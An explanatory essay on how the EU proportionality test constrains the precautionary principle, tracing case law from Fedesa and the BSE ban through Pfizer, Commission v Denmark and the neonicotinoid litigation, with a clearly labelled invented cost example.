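# How proportionality limits and shapes the precautionary principle in European risk regulation

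## The two principles and the Commission's 2000 Communication

The precautionary principle allows authorities to act against a possible serious harm before its existence or extent is scientifically certain. European Union law applies it to the environment, food and public health. Proportionality is a general principle of EU law, so it binds the EU's institutions in every field. Their actions must be suitable for their aim, necessary to achieve it and not excessive. An authority that bans a food additive because it suspects a risk must respect both principles.

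The two principles look hard to combine. Suppose farmers give cattle a growth hormone, and toxicologists cannot yet say whether residues in the meat harm the people who eat it. The precautionary principle allows the authorities to ban the hormone now, but proportionality requires them to justify the ban. The ban must protect consumers, there must be no milder rule, such as a residue limit or a label, that would protect them equally well, and the farmers' losses must not outweigh the gain in safety. Each of these conditions seems to depend on the size of the risk, which is unknown. If the authorities had to prove all three, they could never act early, but if they did not have to because the risk was uncertain, any suspicion would justify any ban.

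EU law takes a middle course between these results. Judges give wide discretion to institutions that make political choices. The institutions choose a level of protection, meaning the degree of safety they want, and tailor the measure to that level because the size of the risk is unknown. On 2 February 2000 the European Commission, the EU's executive, brought the two principles together in one set of guidelines, the *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (the Communication), which consisted mostly of older elements.

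### The proportionality test in Fedesa

The Court of Justice had reviewed a hormone ban ten years earlier. In March 1988 the Council of member states' ministers adopted a directive prohibiting certain hormones in livestock farming. Fedesa, the European federation of the animal health industry, and several manufacturers challenged the British rules implementing the directive, and the High Court in London asked the Court of Justice whether the directive was valid. The challengers argued that scientific evidence showed the five hormones concerned were safe.

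The European Court of Justice's *Fedesa and Others* (1990) states the proportionality test in three parts, here called suitability, necessity and balancing:

- The measure must be appropriate for achieving the objectives that the legislation legitimately pursues.
- It must be necessary for them, so that an authority with several appropriate measures to choose from takes the least onerous.
- Its disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aims.

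The Court then said it would apply the test leniently, because the treaty gave the legislature political responsibility for agriculture and discretion to match. It would strike down a measure only if it was "manifestly inappropriate" to its objective, not merely because a better option existed. The Court treated the scientific basis of the directive with similar restraint, looking only for a manifest error (an obvious mistake of assessment), a misuse of powers or a manifest excess of discretion.

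The industry lost on all three parts. It argued that nobody could enforce the ban and that a black market would follow. The Court replied that other methods of control existed, and that allowing only the "natural" hormones would not obviously prevent a black market either. The industry also argued that information and advice would calm consumers just as well. The Court held that the Council could reasonably doubt whether information and labelling would remove the trade barriers created by differing national rules, given the needs of health protection. It also held that the objectives were important enough to justify even substantial losses to traders. The Court declined to order any inquiry into the evidence of safety. It considered the disagreement among national authorities about the hormones enough to leave the choice with the Council.

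The Court therefore applies the proportionality test more leniently than its wording suggests, at least where the legislature has broad discretion. Fedesa is also not a pure example of precaution, because the directive's stated aims were to remove distortions of competition and to meet consumers' "anxieties and expectations". A ban can serve those aims whether or not the hormones are dangerous, so the Council never had to show how likely harm was. The way an authority describes its objective therefore determines much of what it must later justify.

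### From the North Sea to beef

The precautionary principle developed separately, in international environmental agreements. The European Commission later collected the main texts in an annex to the Communication, and they differ considerably. In 1987 the ministers of the North Sea states accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before there was "absolutely clear scientific evidence" of a causal link. In 1990 they went much further, promising to act against persistent and toxic substances that build up in living things even when no scientific evidence proved that emissions caused the effects. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at the 1992 UN Conference on Environment and Development, is more guarded. It applies to threats of serious or irreversible damage, and provides that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective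 measures". The condition that measures be cost-effective makes something close to proportionality part of the principle itself.

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 brought the precautionary principle into EU law through its environment title, and the principle is now in Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*. The treaty does not define the principle. But the same article required the institutions to take account of available scientific data and of the potential benefits and costs of "action or lack of action", so European precaution was subject to conditions from the beginning. The treaty did not expressly apply the principle outside environmental policy.

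British authorities identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in 1986. In March 1996, according to a European Court of Justice press release, an independent scientific advisory body identified new cases of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in young people with unusual clinical signs. The Commission responded with an emergency ban on exports of British cattle, beef and derived products to other member states and the rest of the world. The United Kingdom asked the Court to annul the ban. Its arguments included that existing controls had already sharply reduced the incidence of BSE, and that milder measures were available, such as a Europe-wide ban on the riskiest tissues or on beef from cattle older than 30 months.

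In its judgment of 5 May 1998 (C-180/96), the European Court of Justice repeated the Fedesa test and the "manifestly inappropriate" standard almost word for word. It then added that where the existence or extent of a risk to human health is uncertain, the institutions may take protective measures without waiting until the reality and seriousness of the risk are fully apparent. The Court drew support from the environment title, which lists the protection of human health among its objectives and requires other EU policies to take environmental protection into account. The passage states the precautionary principle for human health without using the word "precautionary".

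The place of the passage matters as much as its content. It belongs to the Court's answer on proportionality, and the Court used the uncertainty product by product to explain why the ban was not excessive:

- For calves, scientists did not know whether a cow could pass the disease to her young, and Britain had no tagging system that would prove which mothers were healthy.
- For beef, the incubation period was long, and inspectors who began unannounced visits in May 1995 had found a significant proportion of slaughterhouses breaking the rules.
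- For semen and embryos, it was enough that nobody had definitively excluded transmission from parent to offspring.

The Court also relied on the fact that the decision was a temporary emergency measure, open to review once more detailed science arrived. The Commission lifted the ban on semen after its veterinary committee gave an opinion. In a companion case referred by the High Court in London, the European Court of Justice (1998) also found no breach of proportionality.

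These judgments partly resolve the apparent conflict. The Court applies the proportionality test even under uncertainty, and treats that uncertainty as one of the facts of the case. It rejected the United Kingdom's alternatives because, in an emergency, nobody could be sure that they would protect people as well as the ban. But the Court's reasoning depended heavily on the urgency and on the ban being temporary, and it left open how the test would apply to a permanent measure against a slow or doubtful harm.

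### The hormone ban at the WTO

The hormone ban was one of these more permanent measures, and by 1998 it had been challenged under world trade law. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement) binds members when they restrict trade to protect human, animal or plant health. Members may choose their own level of protection, but they must base their measures on a risk assessment, may not maintain them "without sufficient scientific evidence", and may not restrict trade more than that level requires. A measure breaks this last rule only if another reasonably available measure would achieve the same level of protection and be significantly less restrictive. This necessity test is much like the one in Fedesa, but it expressly includes the chosen level of protection.

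Article 5.7 makes an exception for incomplete evidence. The annex to the Commission's Communication lists the four conditions that WTO case law derives from the article. The scientific information must be insufficient, and the member must base its measure on the pertinent information available. The member must then seek the missing evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. A measure that fails any of these conditions breaches the article.

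When the United States and Canada challenged the hormone ban, the European side said it was not invoking Article 5.7 but argued that precaution was a general rule of international law that should guide the interpretation of the whole agreement. In January 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, declined to decide whether such a rule existed. It found precaution reflected in Article 5.7 and in members' right to set a high level of protection, and it told panels to bear in mind that responsible governments act prudently where harm may be irreversible. But precaution could not override the duty to base a measure on a risk assessment. According to the Office of the US Trade Representative's summary, *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*, the ban failed because it was not rationally related to the conclusions of the Europeans' own assessments.

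The WTO thus ruled against a ban that the Court of Justice had upheld, partly because the two applied different standards of review. The Court of Justice had checked only for manifest error, whereas WTO panels must make an "objective assessment of the facts", a standard that the Appellate Body placed between total deference and a fresh decision on the merits. The EU missed its deadline of 13 May 1999 for complying, and on 26 July the WTO authorised the United States to retaliate against European goods worth $116.8 million a year. The United States did so by imposing duties of 100 per cent. Canada also suspended trade concessions on 26 July, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48* page.

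### Why the Commission wrote guidelines

The Commission had begun drafting before the retaliation. The European Commission's *1998 Annual Report* on consumer policy mentions a paper of 17 October 1998, requested by the commissioner Emma Bonino, that proposed a definition of the precautionary principle and six guidelines for applying it. Officials circulated the paper to consumer organisations and professional bodies. In a resolution on consumer policy of 13 April 1999, which ministers adopted unanimously according to Hansard (1999), the Council urged the Commission to be "even more determined" to follow the precautionary principle and to develop clear and effective guidelines for it as a priority.

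That wording combines a call for more precaution with a call for rules about it, and the Commission's own explanation reflects both aims. *Commission adopts Communication on Precautionary Principle* (2000), the European Commission's press release of 2 February, refers to recent events that had shaken public confidence in official decisions, and presents the guidelines as a guard against the use of precaution as "a disguised form of protectionism". After the hormone dispute, trading partners suspected that Europe used doubtful science to keep out foreign food, and a published method would help to show that it did not. The commissioners for enterprise, health and the environment presented the Communication together.

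The Commission also faced pressure from the other direction. About a week before the Communication was published, Agence Europe's *In a memorandum, the EEB sets out its concept of "precautionary principle"* (2000) reported that the European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental organisations, had urged the Commission not to hold the principle back for financial reasons. The Communication partly met this request. It requires an examination of costs, as the treaty's environment title already did, but gives the protection of public health greater weight than economic considerations.

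### The structure and status of the Communication

The European Commission separates two decisions, one of which is whether to act at all. This decision arises when a scientific evaluation has identified a possible harm but cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. The Communication calls the answer "eminently political" because it depends on how much risk a society is willing to accept. Doing nothing can be legitimate, as can measures well short of a ban, such as funding research or warning the public. *The precautionary principle*, a study by the European Parliament's research service, similarly reports that most experts do not think the principle calls for any specific measure.

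The other decision is how to act, and here the Commission accepts legal limits. A precautionary measure has to satisfy five general principles:

- Proportionality: the measure fits the chosen level of protection and does not aim at zero risk.
- Non-discrimination: comparable situations receive the same treatment unless there are objective grounds for a difference.
- Consistency: the measure resembles those that authorities have already taken in similar circumstances.
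- Examination of benefits and costs: the authority compares acting with not acting, in the short and the long term.
- Examination of scientific developments: the authority reviews the measure as knowledge advances.

The Communication's opening summary lists a sixth item, the power to make someone responsible for producing the missing scientific evidence. The body of the text covers this separately, under the burden of proof.

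The Commission applies all five principles to risk management in general, including cases where the science is complete, and says that reliance on precaution is "no excuse" for departing from them. It also divides the Court's three-part proportionality test in Fedesa between two of the principles. Suitability and necessity fall under proportionality, since a measure must be able to achieve the chosen level of protection and the authority must consider less restrictive ways of achieving it. Balancing falls under the examination of benefits and costs.

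The Communication is legal guidance, not legislation. It states that it in no way modifies the treaty or EU legislation and that it is not the last word. The Commission left decision-makers "and ultimately the courts" to work out what the principle means. In December 2000 the Council backed the text politically with a resolution, printed by Agence Europe, that endorsed its broad lines and called on the Commission to apply its guidelines systematically, but this did not turn them into legislation. Some of the Communication is also advocacy, especially the claim that precaution had become a "full-fledged and general principle of international law". Two years earlier, the Appellate Body had found that question too unsettled to answer.

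The scope of the precautionary principle is less open to dispute within the EU. The Commission treated precaution as a general principle that covers human, animal and plant health as well as the environment, and the Council agreed. RECIPES, an EU-funded research project, went further in a later policy brief. It found that in principle there are no defined limits to the risks or technologies precaution can cover, although the legislation in each field shapes how authorities apply it.

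## Deciding whether the evidence justifies precaution

In food law, a regulator reaches a precautionary decision in stages. It identifies a possible harm, obtains as complete a scientific evaluation as possible, describes what remains uncertain, sets the level of protection and then decides whether to act. Scientists do most of the work in the first three stages, which make up the risk assessment. Setting the level of protection and deciding whether to act are political tasks and belong to risk management.

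The evaluation starts from a hazard, a property of a product that can cause harm. Scientists study how the harm occurs and at what dose, estimate how much of the product people are exposed to, and combine these findings to estimate the risk, which is the probability and severity of the harm. The Commission's Communication attributes the uncertainty in such estimates to the variables scientists choose, their measurements, samples and models, and the causal link they assume. Toxicologists also build in margins of caution, such as setting the safe dose for people far below the dose that leaves laboratory animals unharmed. The Communication treats these margins as ordinary scientific practice. The precautionary principle applies later, when politicians and officials decide what to do about the remaining uncertainty.

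### The advice on virginiamycin

The EU's lower court, the Court of First Instance (now the General Court), worked through these stages in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). For decades farmers had added low doses of antibiotics to animal feed to speed up growth. One of these was virginiamycin, which belongs to the streptogramin family. Doctors regarded another streptogramin, Synercid, as a last resort against hospital infections that no longer responded to other drugs, although it was not yet authorised in Europe. The fear was that bacteria in livestock would become resistant to virginiamycin, reach people through food, and pass their resistance to bacteria that make people ill, so that Synercid would stop working too.

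Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed and sent its evidence to the Commission, which consulted the Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition. On 10 July 1998 the committee answered that the additive posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. Olivier Segnana recounts in the *German Law Journal* (2002) that the committee sympathised with the Danish concern but thought the data did not justify a ban. It wanted figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people before anyone attempted a full risk assessment. It expected no harm while scientists gathered those figures, and probably none for some years afterwards.

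The Council nevertheless banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in December 1998, and it had several grounds for departing from the committee's advice. The committee had considered only Denmark, where doctors did not use streptogramins and other drugs still worked, but the Council had to consider the whole Community, where resistant infections were spreading in several member states. The committee had looked for an imminent danger, but experts told the court that resistance is almost irreversible and persists long after farmers stop using the drug. Denmark also submitted a new experiment on live rats after the committee gave its opinion. Expert bodies in Sweden and the Netherlands and a committee of the House of Lords had reviewed the same field and recommended ending the practice.

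The court accepted that a political authority may overrule its scientists, because a scientific committee has no democratic mandate. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), an authority that does so must examine all the relevant aspects of the case carefully and impartially, including the committee's reasoning. It must also explain its disagreement at a scientific level at least equal to that of the opinion it rejects.

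### Unproven risks and hypothetical risks

The court held that, as in the BSE case, an authority need not wait for conclusive proof. But it may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, based on conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified. The data available at the time of the decision must adequately support the risk. The Council conceded at the hearing that a mere hazard would not have justified the ban, because every modern medicine carries one.

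The evidence on virginiamycin consisted of separate pieces:

- A Danish study found resistant *Enterococcus faecium*, a gut bacterium that can infect weakened patients, in pork (22 per cent) and poultry (54 per cent) on sale in shops.
- A Dutch farmer and one of his turkeys carried resistant strains with the same genetic fingerprint.
- Bacteria of this species passed the resistance gene to one another in a test tube, and later in the intestines of live rats.

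Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the Council's inferences from the evidence, though it did not dispute that each stage of the transmission was possible. It argued that the farmer might have infected the turkey, or that both might have caught the bacteria elsewhere. It also objected that the laboratory experiments used nearly identical strains, which exchange genes easily, and that the rats lacked normal gut bacteria. People had used virginiamycin in feed for more than thirty years without a known infection traceable to it. When the judges asked what proof would suffice, Pfizer named the first infection, the first proven colonisation of a human gut or the first proven transfer to a person.

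The court held that both Pfizer and the scientific committee had misunderstood the precautionary principle. The research they wanted would have measured the harm that the principle is meant to prevent. Some of it was impossible to carry out. Experts on both sides agreed that *E. faecium* is so common in the environment that nobody can trace a given sample to its source, and the Council's expert explained that nobody can observe two bacteria exchanging genes in natural conditions. Without deciding which scientists were right, the court found that the Council had enough evidence to conclude that a risk existed, and that contrary evidence did not make this conclusion a manifest error.

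In this case, the risk counted as real but unproven because there was some evidence for every link in the causal chain, although nobody had observed the whole chain. The court required rigorous reasoning but set no minimum probability of harm. The authority decides what probability and severity of harm society should not have to accept. In doing so, it may consider how severe the harm would be, whether it is reversible and whether it might appear only after a delay. It is not allowed to aim for zero risk, because nobody can prove that an additive will never cause harm.

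The companion case, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), concerned bacitracin zinc, another of the four antibiotics, which the Council had banned without consulting the committee. The Court of First Instance held that an authority may skip this consultation only in exceptional circumstances and with adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity. It found that both conditions were met, because the Council had opinions on related antibiotics and reports from national and international bodies, and could treat antibiotics used in both feed and human medicine as a class. The court still required a risk assessment, but accepted one that the Council had pieced together from work on similar products. Federico Ferri, in the *Nordic Journal of European Law* (2025), therefore goes somewhat too far in describing *Alpharma* as a case in which the court applied the precautionary principle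 although the institution had carried out no prior risk assessment.

### The proportionality challenge

Pfizer also argued that the ban was disproportionate. The court repeated the three-part test from *Fedesa* and, as in that case, asked only whether the ban was manifestly inappropriate.

On suitability, Pfizer pointed out that resistance in people comes mainly from doctors prescribing too many antibiotics, which a ban on feed additives would not change. The court replied that better prescribing would complement the ban but could not replace it. Industry associations added that the ban might make matters worse, since farmers would need more antibiotics to treat sick animals. The court had data on this from Sweden, which had banned antibiotic growth promoters in 1986. Swedish farmers had serious animal health problems for about three years before better hygiene solved them, and total antibiotic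 use on farms fell. Productivity recovered except in pig farming, where it stayed 2 per cent lower. The court acknowledged that Sweden was a favourable case, with few animals per farm area and at most 1.5 per cent of Community production, and that the effects could be worse in Denmark, the Netherlands or France.

A company that loses the argument about whether a risk exists has few arguments left on proportionality. In Pfizer's case, the court's finding on risk largely settled whether the measure was necessary. Pfizer wanted the Council to wait for further research, but the court had already held that the Council could act without it. When it balanced the interests at stake, the court gave public health precedence over economic interests. The proportionality challenge therefore failed mostly because of conclusions the court had reached when it reviewed the evidence.

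### Article 7 of the General Food Law

While *Pfizer* was pending, the EU put the precautionary principle for food into legislation, in Article 7 of Regulation 178/2002, the General Food Law. Under Article 7(1), authorities may adopt provisional measures if an assessment of the available information identifies possible harmful effects on health but scientific uncertainty persists. The measures must be necessary to ensure the EU's chosen high level of health protection, and may apply until authorities have the information for a fuller assessment. Article 7(2) requires the measures to be proportionate and subject to review.

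| | The Communication (2000) | Article 7 (2002) |
|---|---|---|
| Interests protected | Environment; human, animal and plant health | Health, within food law |
| Trigger | "Reasonable grounds for concern" that effects may be inconsistent with the chosen level of protection | A possibility of harmful effects, with persisting uncertainty |
| Proportionality | Measures fit the chosen level of protection and do not aim at zero risk | Measures are proportionate and restrict trade no more than that level requires, with regard to technical and economic feasibility |
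| Review | As science develops; measures may last while data are inconclusive and the risk is too high | Within a reasonable period, depending on the risk and the information needed |
| Legal force | Guidance | Binding |

Read literally, Article 7 sets a lower threshold for precaution than the Communication, because a "possibility" of harm is easier to show than reasonable grounds for concern. *Pfizer* narrows the gap, since the courts would not accept a possibility based on conjecture. The duties in Article 7(2) resemble those in the WTO's SPS Agreement. Article 7 does not list non-discrimination, consistency or the comparison of benefits and costs. The first two still bind EU authorities as general requirements of equal treatment, and the comparison can form part of the proportionality assessment.

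More specific legislation can displace Article 7. In *Fidenato* (2017), which Ferri discusses, Italy had banned the growing of a genetically modified maize that the EU had authorised. The law on genetically modified food allowed national emergency measures only where a serious risk was evident. The Court of Justice held that Italy could not rely on the broader precautionary principle to avoid that condition. EU scientists had already assessed the maize, so remaining uncertainty alone did not allow a member state to reopen the question.

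### Denmark's rule on enriched food

Denmark had acted on specific evidence when it banned virginiamycin, but it allowed producers to sell food with added vitamins or minerals only if the addition met a nutritional need in the Danish population. A breakfast cereal sold lawfully in another member state could therefore be unlawful in Denmark even if nobody had found anything harmful in it. The Commission sued, arguing that the practice obstructed the free movement of goods.

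In *Commission v Denmark* (C-192/01, September 2003), the Court of Justice accepted that where the EU has not harmonised the rules and the science is uncertain, a member state may choose its own level of protection and require approval before foods with added nutrients are sold. It also accepted that too much of some vitamins can be harmful, and that authorities may consider everything else people eat. But a state that invokes precaution must first identify the possible harmful effects of the added nutrients, then assess the risk comprehensively using the most reliable data and the latest international research. Restrictions are justified if the results remain inconclusive and real harm is still likely should the risk materialise.

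Denmark had skipped these stages. Its practice did not distinguish between vitamins and minerals, or between the levels of risk each might pose. A lack of nutritional need could be one factor in an assessment, but could not justify a total ban by itself, because food that nobody needs may still be harmless. The EFTA Court, which interprets European market rules for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, had already ruled against a Norwegian ban on cornflakes fortified with vitamins and iron.

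*Commission v Denmark* is hard to reconcile with *Alpharma*, where the judges accepted a measure covering a whole class of products. The evidence explains part of the difference. Antibiotics used in both feed and medicine could plausibly cause harm in the same way, while Denmark's category of enriched food contained substances with very different risks. The rest of the difference probably arose because the Council was making agricultural policy with wide discretion, whereas Denmark was relying on an exception to free movement, which the Court interprets strictly.

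### Who must produce the evidence

By default, an authority that wants to restrict a product must supply the scientific basis. In *Pfizer* this meant showing that the Council had assessed the risk as thoroughly as possible before acting and had sufficient indications of a risk. The burden then passed to Pfizer, which had to show a manifest error in that assessment. Pfizer could use only information available when the Council acted, so an antibiotic that came on the market later did not help its case.

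Prior approval reverses the usual burden of proof, because producers may not sell a product until they have shown that it is acceptably safe. Legislators require it for additives, pesticides, medicines and other products that they consider potentially dangerous. The producer pays for the studies, and gaps in the evidence count against the producer. In the Communication, the Commission accepted this reversal where legislation provides for it. Where no approval system exists, an authority may place the burden on a producer in a particular case, but the Commission refused to make that a general rule.

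People who want more precaution have objected to the reversal. Paulini's *Fact or Fiction* describes how activists who had damaged glyphosate weedkillers in a French shop invoked the precautionary principle in their defence. Their case led the Court of Justice to examine the EU's approval procedure for pesticides, in which the manufacturer supplies the safety studies. The Court found nothing in the procedure that breached the principle. A manufacturer has an interest in favourable results, but it also has the product and the money to test it, and the authorities must check its evidence independently.

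Approval does not permanently shift the burden of proof. The Council could withdraw its approval of the additive virginiamycin once it had serious health reasons for reserving the streptogramins for medical use. It did not have to prove that the original approval was mistaken.

### The circularity objection

The proportionality test may constrain an authority very little if the authority chooses its own level of protection and courts then ask whether its measure is proportionate to that level. An authority that wants a ban can choose a level that only a ban would achieve. Something close to this happened with virginiamycin, where the Council aimed to keep streptogramins effective in human medicine. Any continued use in feed might have added to resistance, so lowering the dose or treating fewer animals would almost by definition have fallen short of that aim.

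Giandomenico Majone, a scholar of European regulation, criticised the precautionary principle more broadly in *What Price Safety?* (2002). He accepted precaution in limited cases, such as an imminent danger of irreversible damage, but thought it unsound as a general approach to risk. The Communication sets separate rules for cases where evidence is insufficient, whereas Majone argued that scientific information is never complete, so cases differ only in their degree of uncertainty. He also argued that precaution diverts money and attention from large, familiar risks to small, poorly understood ones, and that governments can use it for protectionism. One of his examples was the EU's strict limit on aflatoxins, toxins from mould on nuts and cereals. World Bank economists had estimated that, compared with the international standard, the limit would cost African exporters about $670 million a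 year and prevent roughly 1.4 deaths per billion people. A court would not weigh that cost against that benefit if it asked only whether the limit was necessary for the EU's chosen level of protection.

The main constraint on an authority is arguably the reasoning it has to give. Paskalev (2012), in *Taking Reasoning Seriously*, argues that the judges in *Pfizer* reviewed whether the Council's conclusions followed from its premises, without deciding whether the premises were true. An authority that states its reasons must then act consistently with them. If it supports strawberry farmers because strawberries are healthy, it must reconsider when new research shows that they are not. Paskalev also gives a real example involving antibiotic resistance. The European Food Safety Authority had cleared a genetically modified potato partly because the antibiotics affected were unimportant in medicine.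 The World Health Organization then classed them as very important, and the authority came under heavy pressure to change its opinion. It kept its conclusion but changed its reasoning, which damaged its credibility. The General Court later annulled the potato's authorisation, but on the procedural ground that the Commission had not put its amended proposal before the national representatives.

This reply answers part of the objection. An authority cannot create evidence by choosing a strict level of protection, and Denmark lost because it had not done the assessment. The ban on zero-risk aims excludes the most extreme levels, and the consistency requirement makes it harder to set a severe level for one product and a lax one for its competitors. The Council, for example, left four antibiotics on the market when it banned the other four, and had to defend the distinction. But none of these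 limits determines how much safety is worth the expense. Only the balancing part of the proportionality test addresses that question, and courts apply it leniently when health is at stake. Majone's point about priorities also still holds, because a court reviewing one measure does not see the other risks that the authority could have spent the money on reducing.

### The courts' present approach

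Ferri finds that the EU courts remain deferential. They require scientific evidence, then usually uphold the decision the authority based on it. Some of the scholars he cites doubt that this requirement constrains authorities much, since experts disagree about most risks and an authority can nearly always find uncertainty. Others object that the judges in *Pfizer* examined the microbiology in such detail that they behaved like "a kind of 'super-expert'".

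In *Pfizer* the court reviewed the evidence of risk first and proportionality afterwards. In later cases, Ferri reports, the courts have tended to examine both together, and precaution sometimes becomes just one consideration within the proportionality test. Uncertainty can then help the authority twice, first in establishing the risk and again in justifying its doubts about whether a milder measure would work. In *Nordic Info* (2023), on Belgium's pandemic travel bans, the Court of Justice told the national court to ask whether masks, distancing and regular testing would evidently have achieved the same result. A traveller or company challenging such a ban therefore has to show that milder measures would clearly have been enough, even though little was known about the virus at the time.

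Judicial deference has limits when the scientific work is defective. In August 2025 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of the EU's classification of certain titanium dioxide powders as suspected carcinogens when inhaled. The scientific committee had calculated how much dust would overload the lungs without properly accounting for how the particles clump together. The case concerned hazard classification, not a precautionary ban, but the committee made the kind of error that *Pfizer* requires authorities to avoid by examining all the relevant facts. Ferri also finds that courts scrutinise national measures more closely than EU ones, and suggests that keeping proportionality more separate from precaution could strengthen the safeguards against excessive discretion.

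## Choosing a proportionate measure and defending it in court

Once the evidence justifies precaution, the authority must choose a measure, from a warning label to a total ban. Section 6.3 of the Commission's Communication explains how to apply its five general principles to that choice. Pesticides are a good test of this guidance. In 2013 the Commission restricted four insecticides to protect bees, three in one regulation and the fourth in another. On 17 May 2018 the General Court upheld the restrictions in the first regulation and annulled most of those in the second.

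### The checklist in section 6.3

An official who follows section 6.3 has eight points to check:

1. The measure does not aim at zero risk. It has to achieve the chosen level of protection and should go no further.
2. No less restrictive measure would achieve the same level. The Communication suggests reducing exposure, tightening controls, setting provisional limits and advising the people most at risk.
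3. If the measure is a total ban, nothing milder is enough. The Communication accepts that a ban is sometimes the only possible response, and that an incomplete risk assessment can leave few other options.
4. The assessment includes harms that appear only after a long delay. If exposure today will damage an ecosystem in twenty years, the authority can prevent the damage only by acting today.
5. Like cases receive like treatment, and different cases different treatment, unless there are objective grounds for doing otherwise.
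6. The measure is comparable in nature and scope to those already adopted in equivalent areas where the scientific data are complete.
7. The official has compared the likely consequences of acting and of not acting. The comparison includes an economic analysis where this is appropriate and feasible, but also covers effectiveness and public acceptability.
8. Someone will review the measure as the science develops.

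The first four points are part of the principle of proportionality. The sixth limits how much stricter a measure can be because of uncertainty. If authorities only restrict the spraying of a well-studied insecticide that kills bees, they need a reason to ban a less studied one that they suspect of the same effect.

### An invented example

All figures in this example are invented. Suppose an insecticide harms bees and the government will accept the loss of at most 5 per cent of bee colonies. Officials are considering three measures and have a central and a pessimistic estimate of the colony losses that would remain under each.

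| Measure | Cost | Colony loss, central estimate | Colony loss, pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning labels | €5 million | 4% | 12% |
| Partial ban | €60 million | 2% | 4% |
| Total ban | €200 million | 0.5% | 1% |

On the central estimate, all three measures are suitable because each keeps losses below 5 per cent. Labels are the least burdensome, so neither ban is necessary. On the pessimistic estimate, labels fail, and the partial ban becomes the least burdensome measure that works. Using the pessimistic estimate therefore adds €55 million to the cost, although the level of protection has not changed. An annex to the Communication says that a cautious authority with inadequate data may assume the worst case, but adds that combining several worst-case assumptions will exaggerate the real risk.

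Suppose the government tightens the level of protection to 2 per cent. The partial ban just meets this level on the central estimate, but only the total ban meets it on the pessimistic one. This illustrates the circularity objection, because the total ban was excessive at 5 per cent and has become necessary without any new evidence about the insecticide.

Balancing also requires comparing each measure's extra benefit with its extra cost. On the pessimistic estimate, moving from labels to a partial ban prevents 8 percentage points of colony loss for an extra €55 million, or about €7 million a point. Moving from a partial to a total ban prevents another 3 points for an extra €140 million, or about €47 million a point. If society valued each point at €20 million, the partial ban would be worth its extra cost on the pessimistic estimate but not on the central one. The total ban would not be worth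 its extra cost on either estimate.

A court that relied on this calculation would strike down the total ban even though no other measure reliably achieved the 2 per cent level. In effect, it would be ruling that the government had chosen too strict a level. EU judges leave that choice to political institutions, which is one reason they apply the balancing test so leniently. The calculation also depends on the price put on a lost colony, which people who care about wild plants that need pollinators might set much higher than farmers would.

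### The neonicotinoid restrictions

For pesticides, legislation sets much of the level of protection. Under Regulation 1107/2009, the Pesticides Regulation, the EU approves active substances and the member states authorise the products that contain them. Since June 2011 the EU may approve a substance only if honeybees' exposure to it will be negligible, or if it will have no "unacceptable acute or chronic effects on colony survival and development". The regulation does not put a number on "unacceptable". The Commission decides which effects are unacceptable, and it may review an approval at any time.

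The Commission used this power against three neonicotinoid insecticides, clothianidin, thiamethoxam and imidacloprid. Studies published in 2012 suggested that low doses stopped foraging bees from finding their way back to the hive and slowed the growth of bumblebee colonies. In January 2013 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reported high acute risks from dust released during sowing, from residues in nectar and pollen, and from guttation droplets, which plants exude and bees drink. It also reported large gaps in the data.

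In May 2013 the Commission prohibited all amateur use of the three substances and most uses on about 100 crops, including maize, oilseed rape and sunflowers. It still allowed professional use in greenhouses and spraying after flowering. A study commissioned by the European Parliament had recommended a total ban, but the commissioner responsible said this would be unjustified because EFSA had identified some safe uses.

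Bayer and Syngenta, the manufacturers, asked the court to annul the restrictions, and Syngenta also claimed at least €367.9 million in compensation. The General Court of the European Union rejected every claim in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018). Because the substances were already approved, the Commission had to show that they no longer met the approval criteria, but it needed only solid evidence that raised reasonable doubt about whether they still did. On Bayer's appeal, the Court of Justice of the European Union added in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021) that once such evidence exists, the manufacturer must again prove that its substance meets the criteria.

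The parties agreed that a colony would be in danger if enough of its bees died, but disagreed on how many. The Commission considered losses above 3.5 per cent of a colony's bees more than negligible. Bayer pointed to a draft guideline of 7 per cent, and Syngenta's employees put the threshold above 20 per cent in a study. The General Court held that the Commission could act without waiting for scientists to settle the figure.

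The manufacturers had proposed several milder measures, and the court examined why the Commission had thought them insufficient:

- Labels and instructions work only if people follow them. Bayer told the court that about 80 per cent of consumers always or mostly read pesticide labels, but the survey it relied on gave 66 per cent.
- Filters on sowing machines let some of the finest dust through, according to an Italian research programme.
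- EFSA could not exclude significant exposure even with deflectors, which direct the dust away from bees. Like filters, they do nothing about nectar, pollen or guttation.
- Monitoring collects information about a risk but does not reduce it.

Doubt about whether these measures would work was enough, and the Commission did not have to prove that they would fail. The court applied this reasoning even to the ban on amateur use indoors. It accepted that treating a houseplant indoors was unlikely to harm bees, but thought that some people would use the product outdoors anyway. It preferred the certainty of a complete ban to relying on users' consciences. On appeal, the Court of Justice agreed that authorities may consider how feasible controls are when they decide what risk is acceptable.

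The judges did examine the scientific reasoning. EFSA had not assessed spraying on leaves, so the Commission had to argue that it posed similar risks to the uses EFSA had assessed. It argued that the insecticide moved from the leaves into the pollen, but its only evidence was a study of a different and less toxic neonicotinoid. The General Court rejected this argument but accepted another, that spray falls on the soil and the plant takes it up through its roots.

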